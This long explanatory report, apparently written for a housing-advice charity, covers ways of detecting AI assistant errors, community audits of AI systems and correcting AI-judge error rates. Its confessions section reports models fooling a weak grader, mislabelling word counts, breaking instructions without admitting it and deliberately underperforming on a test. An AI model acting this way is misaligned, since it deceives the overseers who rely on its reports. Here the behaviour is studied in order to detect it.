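In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested ways of detecting errors in four open models' answers to science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. For errors that varied, semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, which means it was usually higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. For self-consistent errors, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, or roughly chance. This partly follows from the definition, since right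 answers sometimes vary and self-consistent errors never do. But methods that ask the model whether its answer is true, or that read its internal signals, also worked less well on these errors.

How common such errors are depends on the model and the questions. In a pilot study in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of one small model's false answers were identical in all ten runs. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They didn't test today's leading models, but if the trend continues, a check based on disagreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

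Asking a second model may help to catch errors. When one of the models in Tan and colleagues' study made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. An adviser could put the lodger's question to a rival product and look into any difference between the answers. Sánchez's results suggest some caution, because the six leading models tended to fail on the same questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were failed by most of the models before the provisional correction to the marking, but only 14% after it. Two models would also agree on a wrong answer if both relied on the same outdated leaflet.

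Rewording the question is another option. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes between errors that disappear when a user rewords the question and errors that recur however it is worded. If a reworded question gets the right answer, the information was already in the model. The paper uses "confabulation" for errors that recur, while the work on semantic entropy uses it for errors that vary. An adviser who reads that a tool "detects confabulations" should ask which kind the supplier means.

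### Checking claims against sources

A source check compares the draft with documents, in this case the charity's leaflets. The tool splits the draft into claims, searches the leaflets for a passage relevant to each one, and has an AI judge decide whether the passage supports the claim. If no passage supports the claim about two months' notice, the tool marks that sentence.

This check can catch an error the model makes every time. For example, the model may have learned the old notice period in training and keep repeating it even though the folder contains the new leaflet. But if the leaflet in the folder is out of date, the wrong period passes the check.

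A claim can also match its source and still be wrong for the tenant. In the first of the five traces the adviser read, the assistant took the notice period from the leaflet for ordinary tenants and applied it to a lodger. A tool that only compared the sentence with that leaflet would mark it as fully supported. It also wouldn't flag that the draft left out Friday's deadline, because it checks only the claims the draft makes. It can raise a false alarm when a correct claim rests on something outside the folder, such as an adviser's knowledge of a local court.

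Many products show citations, which can look like the result of such a check even when nobody has made one. Sánchez points out that a citation is only a reference supplied by the model. It doesn't prove anything until somebody compares the claim with the cited passage. While preparing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5, Sánchez received accurate tables of results alongside three false statements about how the study worked. The tone was the same throughout, and only checking the original documents revealed the mistakes. A check of the numbers alone would have passed the whole answer, which is why a tool should attach its warning to a particular claim. This single incident doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

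The adviser also has to be able to open the source. With a link to the exact sentence in the leaflet, she can check the answer against it in a few seconds, but on a busy day she probably won't follow up a reference to a 40-page PDF.

### When the system reports its own shortcuts

An AI system may fail in ways unrelated to facts, such as ignoring an instruction or taking a shortcut that makes the result look finished. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) described a way to train a model to report such failures itself.

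After the model has answered, the system asks it for a second output, called a *confession*. The confession lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, whether the answer met each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a grader scores the main answer on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, but scores the confession only on honesty. Admitting a shortcut in the confession doesn't lower the main answer's score, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

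In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the actual counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met this requirement.

The grader can be fooled too, so it isn't obvious that a model would learn to be honest. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually easier, because pointing to a real fault is easier than inventing a consistent story. If a false confession would fool the grader half the time, an honest one earns a higher average score as long as it convinces the grader more often than that. OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. During training, the model increasingly fooled the grader with the letters, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted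 nearly all of its failures.

#### The error rates

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so users can't work out from it what share of violations went unconfessed. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The text of the announcement gives no comparable average for false alarms.

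Almost all of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its own mistake. This is a serious limitation for the charity. A confession might reveal that the assistant promised a phone call without putting it in the calendar, but ordinary code could check the calendar more reliably. If the assistant has no information about the new notice period, it can't confess to getting the period wrong.

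The follow-up by Barak and colleagues reports on a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version was more likely to name the requirement it had broken, while the untrained version more often expressed uncertainty. An adviser who asks an ordinary assistant whether it followed her instructions may therefore get a vague answer. On one test, which checked whether the model deliberately did badly, the results seemed to get worse after training. Most of these cases were borderline because the model said it had given wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a high score.

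Barak and colleagues also found that, in many of their tests, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning did better than one that read its confession. However, several of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions aren't designed to report. They also expect a confession to miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Both reports come from the team that developed the method, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept, so the charity shouldn't rely on it before outsiders have tested it.

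### How people respond

An accurate signal is useless if it doesn't change what the reader believes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from figures in the model that users normally don't see.

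In the first experiments, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the participants' judgments did. The explanations therefore left out useful information about reliability that was present in the models' internal confidence.

For the other 179 participants, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that an uncertain answer began with an expression of doubt, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at spotting wrong answers.

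The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old by now. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects and had to judge the answers by the explanations. A housing adviser can draw on her own knowledge, but when an enquiry falls outside her field, she is in much the same position as the participants.

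In the experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), providing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased their reliance on right ones. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is less useful because it appears on right and wrong answers alike. The researchers presume that broken links or worthless sources wouldn't help. They also identify contradictions within an explanation as a sign of unreliability that users can notice without a tool. If a draft gives a period as four weeks in one paragraph and two months in another, a tool could highlight both.

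#### Showing several answers

A tool could also show the adviser several answers and let her judge the variation. Reif and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing a single answer encouraged too much trust, while seeing several helped people understand that the model's output depends partly on chance. Long lists of outputs had overwhelmed the researchers they interviewed, so Reif and colleagues built GROVE, which merges many outputs into one diagram. Each output is a path, and the paths run together where outputs share words and split where they differ.

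In three online experiments, participants used both the diagram and a plain list to judge short descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game:

| Task | People recruited | People in the accuracy comparison | More accurate display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 47 | 36 | Diagram, by 12 percentage points |
| Answer detailed questions about one set | 44 | 26 | List, by about 6 points |
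| Find specific differences between two sets | 40 | 40 | List, by 10 points |

The researchers excluded some participants from the comparison because they ran out of time with one of the displays. The results suggest that a diagram is good for seeing how much answers vary and a list is good for reading their content. Most participants liked the idea of combining the two.

Both displays presented many outputs, so the experiments don't show whether either would stop someone from accepting a wrong answer. Agreement among outputs could even mislead users. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, the answer was always Zeus, even at settings meant to increase variety. Similarly, if ten drafts all gave the same outdated notice period, they would presumably reassure an adviser who ought to be suspicious.

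### Needless doubt and ignored warnings

A warning on a right answer can also do harm. The adviser may spend ten minutes confirming the answer, or replace a correct notice period with a wrong one. Even a well-calibrated model can cause needless doubt. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best models in *ConfidenceBench*, was underconfident on all four kinds of questions, so a tool that showed a warning when the model's confidence was below 90% would have marked some answers that deserved more trust.

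The tool that detects more failures isn't always the better choice. Suppose again that 40 of the charity's 400 monthly drafts are wrong. A sensitive tool marks 200 drafts, including 36 of the wrong ones. A stricter tool marks 50, including 28 of the wrong ones. At ten minutes per warning, checking every draft marked by the sensitive tool would take the advisers about 33 hours a month, compared with about 8 for the stricter one. If the advisers have only 11 hours, they can check about a third of the sensitive tool's warnings and will find about 12 wrong drafts. With the stricter tool, they can check every warning and find all 28 wrong drafts it marked.

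The experiments above give little evidence about what happens after months of use. At the rate Steyvers and colleagues paid, their sessions would have lasted about 25 to 40 minutes, too short for people to get used to a warning and stop reading it. The charity can test this itself, starting with warnings on the claims where a mistake would harm tenants most, such as dates and notice periods. For each warning, the adviser notes whether she checked the draft and whether it was wrong. If only one warning in ten is justified, or if she has stopped checking, the charity should raise the threshold for showing a warning. It should also have someone read 20 or 30 drafts without warnings each month, because a log of warnings doesn't include the failures the tool missed.

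## What do users find when they examine a system together?

Pooling reports helps most with failures that each charity sees only a few times a year. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of drafts wrong overall, but 40% of drafts for tenants who live on houseboats. A charity with five houseboat enquiries a year will typically see two wrong drafts. Even at the 10% error rate, it would see two or more about 8% of the time, so its advisers can reasonably attribute them to chance. If twenty such charities pool their houseboat enquiries, they will find about 40 wrong drafts out of 100, too many to attribute to chance when the overall error rate would produce about 10.

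This works only if the charities also report the drafts that were right. At the ordinary error rate, one or two of the twenty charities would see at least two wrong drafts by chance. If only those charities reported their results, almost any kind of enquiry could look like a weakness.

Sometimes a single user can't see a failure. Portrait AI was an app that turned photos into painted portraits. According to Sara Kingsley's 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most users who shared their altered portraits did not claim that the app was biased. Each had one picture to go by, but a person would have to look at many to tell whether the app changed some people's features more than others'.

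Experts can look at thousands of pictures and still miss problems that users notice quickly. According to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), they may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, or they may not foresee how people will use the system. In 2020, Twitter users found that the site's automatic photo cropping tended to focus on white faces and on women. Lam, Pan and colleagues report in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had apparently tested the software for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none.

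*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collected 15 cases in which people detected or investigated harmful behaviour through their ordinary use of systems ranging from machine translation to credit scoring. The paper includes only cases that left enough of a record for researchers to find, so it doesn't show how often users suspect a bias that isn't there.

People who investigate a system together tend to divide the work. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from four such investigations. Some users proposed an explanation, while others collected examples, supplied context, spread the word or took the matter to someone who could act on it. An adviser with no theory about houseboats can still contribute by sending in three drafts. But on social media nobody makes sure that someone collects counterexamples, and several research tools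 try to give these investigations more structure.

### How IndieLabel predicts a user's opinion

One of these tools is IndieLabel, which Lam, Gordon and colleagues built for people without technical training (*End-User Audits*, 2022). They tried it on Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a comment is. Newspapers such as *The New York Times* have used the program to moderate comments.

People disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A user who wants to know where the program's ratings differ from hers would normally have to label thousands of comments. With IndieLabel, she labels about 20 on a five-point scale, and the tool predicts how she would label the rest.

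IndieLabel makes these predictions with *collaborative filtering*, the method shops use to recommend books that customers with similar tastes have bought. It applies the method to the toxicity program's training data, in which many people have labelled comments. The method needs each person's labels, not just the average for each comment.

In this invented example, Amy and Ben have already labelled five comments on a scale from 1 (not at all toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Cora has labelled only the first three.

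| Comment | Amy | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4: uses a slur that the insulted group has reclaimed | 1 | 4 | ? |
| 5: politely implies that mentally ill people are dangerous | 5 | 1 | ? |

On the first three comments, Cora's labels differ from Amy's by a third of a point on average and from Ben's by 3 points. A simple rule gives each person a weight of 1 / (1 + average difference), which is 0.75 for Amy and 0.25 for Ben. The predictions for Cora are then:

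comment 4: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75

comment 5: 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4

If the toxicity program rates comment 4 at 4 and comment 5 at 2, it is probably too strict for Cora on comment 4 and too lenient on comment 5. Instead of a simple rule like this, IndieLabel trains a model to predict the user's labels. Training takes about 30 seconds, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022). The user then picks a topic or creates one from a few words, and a chart shows where the program agrees and disagrees with her predicted labels. She opens the comments behind the chart, selects examples, explains in her own words what is wrong and sends the developer a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

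#### What 17 people found

Lam and colleagues recruited 17 non-technical people to use the tool. Working separately, they found the same kinds of problems that experts had found in earlier audits, as well as some that had received little attention. The program was too lenient on veiled hate that reinforces a stigma, and too strict on slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. Some participants also found it too strict on comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

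Users didn't always agree. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others didn't want the word in their community at all. No program with a single threshold can satisfy both groups, so the developer has to choose between them or let each community set its own rule. Averaging the users' labels would hide this choice.

Seventeen people can show that a failure exists but not how many users would object to it. They rediscovered known problems, which suggests that the tool leads people to real ones. A later public version lets anyone send a report to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of flaws in AI systems.

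#### Where predicted labels go wrong

Cora has never read comment 4. She may find the slur offensive whoever uses it, and would then have given the comment a 4, as the program did. In that case, only the tool's prediction of her rating would disagree with the program. Her first three labels gave the tool no information about how she rates slurs. A model can predict most of a user's labels well and still be wrong on the unusual topic she came to investigate.

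Predictions also depend on who labelled the original data. With the simple rule above, Cora's prediction for comment 4 has to lie between Amy's 1 and Ben's 4, so it can never be 5. IndieLabel's model doesn't have that limit, but its predictions will presumably be less accurate for anyone whose views are rare among the original labellers. Members of small communities, who might discover the most by using such a tool, may therefore get the least accurate predictions.

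Users can protect themselves by reading each comment before they report it, which the tool makes easy. They shouldn't report the size of a predicted disagreement as a count of failures.

The charity couldn't use this method for notice periods, because a collection of housing letters with individual labels probably doesn't exist and the right notice period isn't a matter of opinion. The method might suit a question on which advisers and tenants can reasonably differ, such as whether a letter sounds cold.

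### WeAudit: comparing, discussing and verifying

IndieLabel's users worked alone, and the only other people involved were those who had labelled the data. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system in which users build on each other's findings about programs that generate images from text. They begin by comparing outputs. A user may see nothing unusual in ten pictures of "a nurse" until they are next to ten pictures of "a doctor" and the two sets differ in more than clothing. Other users can then repeat that specific comparison.

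Next, users discuss what they have noticed. One might try different wording, or recognise a stereotype that another didn't know. A user then writes a structured report that gives developers the evidence and describes the perceived harm. Finally, other people verify the report.

In a three-week study, 45 students used the system to examine Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and produced 164 reports. Another 84 people, recruited online, checked reports and agreed with them about 80% of the time. Most reports therefore made sense to people who hadn't written them, but the reports they disagreed with weren't necessarily wrong. The checkers misjudged some reports that concerned minorities.

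The researchers then interviewed ten industry practitioners who work on generative AI and showed them the design along with reports from the study. The interviews suggest that the workflow helps users describe harms in a form that practitioners can act on. That could help engineers like those interviewed for *Zeno*, who often couldn't reproduce the vague, one-off complaints they received. However, the practitioners only judged the reports in interviews and hadn't yet changed a product because of one. The study also can't show whether busy advisers would put the same effort into reports on drafted letters, because its participants were students examining an image generator.

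### The MonitrLLM pilot

Both of these tools ask people to set time aside to look for problems. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) instead built a browser extension to collect reports from ordinary use. It opens a short form next to ChatGPT, where users describe the conversation, its purpose and how it went, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and paste a link that the researchers use to retrieve the full transcript. By reading the user's purpose alongside the transcript, a reader can often see why the user was unhappy, which a thumbs-down button would not record. Users can delete their reports at any time, and another community could replace the questions with its own.

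Twenty-six students at a university in the north-eastern United States tried it for two weeks, and the results appeared in August 2026. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT as usual and to report any conversations, good or bad, that seemed worth reflecting on. The students submitted 206 reports, but 12 had links that no longer worked, which left 194 from 25 students. Two researchers read the student's notes on each conversation and then the transcript. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's notes or rating indicated that it hadn't met the goal.

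Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5 even though 45 conversations (23.1%) had failed, because many students gave good ratings to conversations that had gone partly wrong. Only about 12 conversations got a 1 or a 2, so at least 33 of the 45 failures must have been rated 3 or higher. One student wrote 16 follow-up messages and gave a 4 to a conversation that someone else might call a success, commenting that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". A team that read only conversations with low ratings would have missed most of what these students complained about.

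In the most common failure, with 15 cases, ChatGPT misunderstood the request or answered a different question. In 10 cases repeated attempts never led to a usable result, and in 7 the student noticed a factual error. One case involved a refusal or limit of the system, and another involved a lack of usable sources. The other 11 students' notes or ratings showed dissatisfaction without a clear reason, which makes this feedback hard to act on.

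The count of seven factual errors is probably too low, because students could report only the errors they noticed. One student noticed that some section numbers came from an older edition of a text, a mistake much like the one with last year's notice period.

#### Why 23.1% isn't ChatGPT's failure rate

The students chose which conversations to report, and nobody knows how the others went. The 26 students sent 206 reports in two weeks. At the suggested pace of one a day, they would have sent 364.

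This choice can distort the result in either direction. If students were three times as likely to report a failed conversation as a successful one, because failures are more memorable, a true failure rate of about 9% would produce the observed figure. If they were only a third as likely, because they gave up in annoyance and closed the browser, the true rate would be about 48%. The calculation works with odds, the number of failures divided by the number of successes:

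true odds = observed odds / (chance of reporting a failure / chance of reporting a success)

The observed odds are 45/149, or about 0.30. Dividing by 3 gives 0.10, which corresponds to a rate of 9%. Dividing by one third gives 0.91, or 48%. More reports of the same kind, even from a million students with the same habits, wouldn't remove the distortion and would only reduce the margin of error.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding an option to capture a random share of conversations. If 23% of the voluntary reports described failures but only 12% of the random conversations contained them, the difference would show how much voluntary reporting overrepresents failures. Someone would still have to judge the random conversations, and the user is best placed to say whether she got what she wanted.

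The results also depend partly on chance, because the 194 conversations come from only 25 people. A few students with unusual habits or a difficult course could shift the results considerably.

#### Do long conversations cause failures?

Students reported failures in 30.0% of conversations with at least one follow-up message and in 12.0% of those without. They sent an average of 6.11 messages in failed conversations and 3.12 in successful ones. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty rather than deep engagement.

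It would be a mistake to conclude from this that users should keep conversations short. A bad first answer is a reason to write again, so in many cases the failure probably caused the length. Hard tasks can also cause both, as the pilot's results for different kinds of work suggest:

| Task | Conversations | With follow-ups | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and debugging | 25 | 80.0% | 32.0% |
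| Writing and editing | 26 | 69.2% | 26.9% |
| Planning and advice | 26 | 69.2% | 11.5% |
| Brainstorming | 13 | 30.8% | 15.4% |

Students followed up equally often on writing and on planning, but writing failed more than twice as often, with seven failures to planning's three. The groups are small, so this difference could be chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that follow-ups alone cause failures.

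The length of a conversation might do some harm, for instance if the model keeps returning to an early misunderstanding. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users either to start a new conversation after a bad answer or to continue the old one.

Conversation length is also an unreliable sign of failure on its own. A tool that marked every conversation with a follow-up as a failure would have caught about 36 of the 45 failures but raised more than 80 false alarms. Length could still be useful for deciding which conversations to read first.

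### Community auditors of public services

People affected by a system often can't use it. A tenant who applies for public housing, for example, never sees the program that ranks the applications. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied what members of the public notice when they get only a description of such a system. Each of the 110 participants read descriptions of up to three of 13 government uses of AI, from allocating housing to detecting immigration fraud. They rated how risky a mistake would be, named groups that might suffer and said which groups the designers should focus on.

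On a scale of 1 to 5, the participants rated the risk of immigration fraud detection at 4.33 on average and that of optimising renewable energy at 3.20. Their ratings rose with the severity that the researchers had assigned to each use, but only by 0.14 points per step, or just over half a point from the bottom to the top of a five-point severity scale.

In 81.5% of the responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected to be at risk, but on average they named only 51.6% of the expected groups. They usually thought of race and national origin where these were relevant, but recognised age in only 43% of the relevant cases and parental status in 29%. The researchers drew up the lists of expected groups, so when participants named veterans, whom no list included, it is unclear whether the participants were wrong or the lists were incomplete.

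These figures support asking several people. If each person independently finds 52% of the groups, two people together will find about 77% and three about 89%. The actual gain would be smaller because most participants overlooked the same groups. A parent on the panel might help more than three additional people without children. Jackson and colleagues didn't test panels, since everyone worked alone, but they note that group discussion might produce richer results.

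The participants in this study predicted where harm might occur without examining any outputs. Their predictions are a good way to choose what to test, but they are not evidence that any of the 13 uses fails. A worked example they saw before they began may also have directed their attention to poverty and inequality. It showed how a fictional social worker who helps people with housing and employment problems would assess a hiring program.

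### Are the participants representative?

The *WeAudit* and MonitrLLM participants were students. Jackson and colleagues recruited through an online platform, got a mostly young and educated sample, and excluded anyone who answered a question about AI bias incorrectly. Few of their participants would have had a personal stake in the systems they assessed.

How representative a group of users needs to be depends on what it claims. A single houseboat tenant with a wrong draft and a copy of the current rules can prove that the failure exists, but showing how common it is requires a random sample. The more lasting harm from an unrepresentative group is that some failures go undiscovered. If no lodger takes part, there may be no report about lodgers, and a reader could mistake the absence of reports for good performance. Twenty charities that pool their findings should therefore ask which tenants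 none of them serves before they try to calculate percentages.

### Can anyone verify the reports?

Wu and Xian (2024) describe user reports as noisy in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*. People begin from vague suspicions, their circumstances differ, and they may blame a system's behaviour on something irrelevant, which can send engineers in the wrong direction. Earlier research they cite found that groups struggled to choose between explanations when reports lacked context, such as who the user was. But Wu and Xian argue against filtering out every report that nobody can reproduce, because one person's report may be the only evidence of a harm to a small group.

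It helps to verify what happened separately from the reporter's judgement of it. An adviser at another charity can use the trace and the current rules to establish whether the assistant gave a houseboat tenant the wrong notice period, and can rerun the enquiry several times to see how often the mistake returns. The reporter's theory about the cause belongs in a separate field, so that a wrong theory doesn't discredit the report of a real failure.

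A majority vote can misjudge whether a picture is demeaning. Suppose only one person in ten knows why members of a small community find an image insulting. If five randomly chosen people vote on the report, the chance that at least three understand the insult is under 1%. The system would reject nearly every such report, and adding voters would make rejection even more likely. The people who run the system could instead ask verifiers who know the community, or record "the output recurs" and "four of five verifiers saw no harm" as two separate results. Recording them separately keeps the report available if more people from the community join later.

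Outsiders still need to do some checking. Members of a community can share a mistaken belief about a system, and a developer who receives 164 reports will want to know which to look at first.

### Who does the work?

In the MonitrLLM pilot, participants entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, a total of $300 for 206 reports, or about $1.46 per report. *WeAudit* raises the problem of "invisible labor", work that improves a product without anyone counting or paying for it. The Eticas Foundation, which develops methods for auditing algorithms, objects that end-user audits and companies' bounty challenges largely shift the burden of auditing to users. Arguably, a supplier that sells an assistant for housing advice should itself test whether the assistant can handle questions about houseboats.

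Payment can address part of this objection by compensating people for their time, but it also attracts some who want the money and have little experience of the problem. Shorter forms reduce the burden, and IndieLabel reduces the number of labels needed from thousands to about twenty. Neither change moves responsibility back to the supplier, which would happen only if the supplier had to respond to reports.

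Users also have their own reasons to take part. The charities need to know about houseboats now, regardless of what the supplier should have done, and they can warn each other the same day. Users benefit most if they own the results and choose the questions. The MonitrLLM students did not choose the questions, because the researchers had written the form.

The work is easy to underestimate because filling in forms is only the visible part. If advisers at twenty charities each send ten reports a month and spend five minutes on each, reporting takes about 17 hours a month in total. Somebody then has to remove duplicates, check the current rules and ask for missing details, which takes another 33 hours a month at ten minutes per report. The charities should agree who will do this work, and who will pay for it, before they collect the first report.

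## How far can the tool's own verdicts be trusted?

Suppose an AI judge reads all 400 of the charity's drafts for a month and marks 60 of them, or 15%, as failures. The true failure rate may be higher or lower because the judge makes mistakes. If it had read only 30 drafts, chance could also have shifted the figure. If all 30 had come from the adviser who handles repairs, the figure would not have covered drafts about lodgers' notice periods. Reading more drafts reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative selection or the judge's mistakes.

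### Too few cases

An adviser reads 30 randomly chosen drafts and finds no failures. If 5% of all drafts were failures, she would still have a 21% chance of finding none in 30 (0.95³⁰). If 10% were failures, the chance would be about 4% (0.9³⁰).

By the usual convention, she can rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate p that she can't rule out after reading n drafts therefore satisfies:

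(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 30 drafts without a failure, p is 9.5%, so she can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Since p is about 3/n for n drafts, she would need about 300 without a failure to claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence.

### Cases that don't resemble the rest

A large sample can still mislead if its mix of enquiries differs from the mailbox's. An adviser who knows how the mixes differ can recalculate the average to match the mailbox, as the charity could with a supplier's separate figures for lodgers and other tenants.

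Often nobody knows how representative a sample is. Voluntary reports like those in the MonitrLLM pilot have this problem. So do traces chosen by a classifier, which, according to *AI Evals*, favour failures the classifier can already find. The guide recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, which gives the charity a part of the sample that it can generalise from.

### Correcting the judge's total

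Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong drafts that the judge marks, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable drafts that it passes. If the charity's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it misses one in five wrong drafts and wrongly marks one in twenty acceptable drafts.

The drafts it marks are a mixture of real failures and false alarms. If r is the true failure rate, then:

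flagged share = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the charity, this is (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.10 / 0.75, which is 13.3%. About 53 of the 400 drafts are probably wrong:

| | Judge marks the draft | Judge passes the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
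| **Draft is wrong** | 43 | 11 (missed failures) | 53 |
| **Draft is acceptable** | 17 (false alarms) | 329 | 347 |
| **Total** | 60 | 340 | 400 |

Because of rounding, the numbers don't all add up exactly.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They treat a correct answer as the "positive" result, whereas the charity is looking for failures, so their sensitivity is the charity's specificity. Anyone who copies published rates into the formula should check which result was counted as positive.

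In this example, the raw figure of 15% was nearly right because the 17 false alarms roughly offset the 11 missed failures. If the assistant changed and only 2% of its drafts were wrong, the same judge would mark 6.5% as wrong, and three quarters of those would be false alarms. If 40% were wrong, it would mark 35%. With this judge's error rates, the raw total is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. Raw totals therefore make an improvement look smaller than it is.

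The formula can give a negative rate. It would do so if the judge marked only 12 of the 400 drafts, because a specificity of 0.95 implies about 20 false alarms even if no draft has the fault. The charity should then suspect chance or an outdated estimate of the specificity.

Correcting the total doesn't improve any single verdict. The charity still doesn't know which of the 60 marked drafts are fine, or where the 11 missed failures are.

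### Measuring a judge's error rates

The adviser can find the two rates by grading some drafts herself, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then comparing her grades with those verdicts. She needs no code for this if the tool can export its verdicts to a spreadsheet. She should work out the two rates separately, because overall agreement is misleading. If 13% of drafts are wrong, a judge that passes everything matches her grades on 87% of drafts but has a sensitivity of zero.

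*AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each kind of failure, and 100 to 200 expert-graded drafts for each judge. Between 10% and 20% of these drafts can go into the judge's instructions as examples. The adviser uses about half of the rest to improve the instructions and keeps the other half for one final check, because rewriting the instructions after a disagreement makes the judge better at the drafts she has just looked at, but not necessarily at new ones. If possible, the final set should include 30 to 50 failures and as many acceptable drafts. She can skip all this if ordinary code can check the requirement.

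Finding enough failures is the hard part. If 13% of drafts are wrong, she would have to read about 230 random ones to find 30 failures. She can add some from complaints, because Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of failures differs between the graded drafts and the mailbox, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. But she shouldn't add failures that the judge itself found, because they would inflate its measured sensitivity. Failures from complaints could also make the judge look more accurate than it is, since mistakes that tenants noticed may be easier to catch.

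#### Planting mistakes

Teams can also create failures themselves. In *EvalSense*, Dejl and Pearson (2026) describe a free tool from NHS England, the body that runs England's health service. The tool tests graders by deliberately damaging texts. Dejl and Pearson tried it on clinical notes from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. A language model changed the notes at three levels: it reworded them without altering the meaning, made small changes to the content, or changed the meaning substantially. A grader did well if its scores fell as the damage increased.

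The AI judges' scores closely tracked the level of damage, with average correlations between 0.92 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. For older metrics that count the words a note shares with a reference text, the figures were only 0.05 to 0.32, so a supplier that still relies on these for free text has little idea of its product's quality.

But the test is fairly easy. A judge that can tell a reworded note from one with a different meaning could still miss a single outdated notice period. The judges also differed on which of six models wrote the best notes. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked a Gemma model first, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen ranked a Qwen model first.

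An adviser can do something similar in about an hour. She takes ten good drafts and makes two copies of each, one reworded and one with a wrong notice period or without the deadline. The judge should pass all the reworded copies and fail all the damaged ones. If it doesn't, she can skip grading 100 drafts. If it does, its sensitivity to the assistant's own mistakes may still be lower, because those are probably less obvious than the ones she introduced.

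### Why human standards shift

The adviser's grades are a reliable standard only if she grades consistently, which is difficult. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this with a tool called EvalGen. EvalGen suggests criteria for a good output and writes several possible graders for each, some in code and some as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down. EvalGen then picks the graders that best match the user's grades and shows how closely they agree.

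Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen on a task in which a model had extracted well-known people, companies and other names from 100 tweets. As they graded the outputs, they changed their minds about what made an output good, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. For instance, two participants wanted every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most were. Another began to wonder whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet contained only "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it."

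One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to be consistent with earlier grades. An AI judge that learned from these grades would have picked up a rule the participant no longer believed in.

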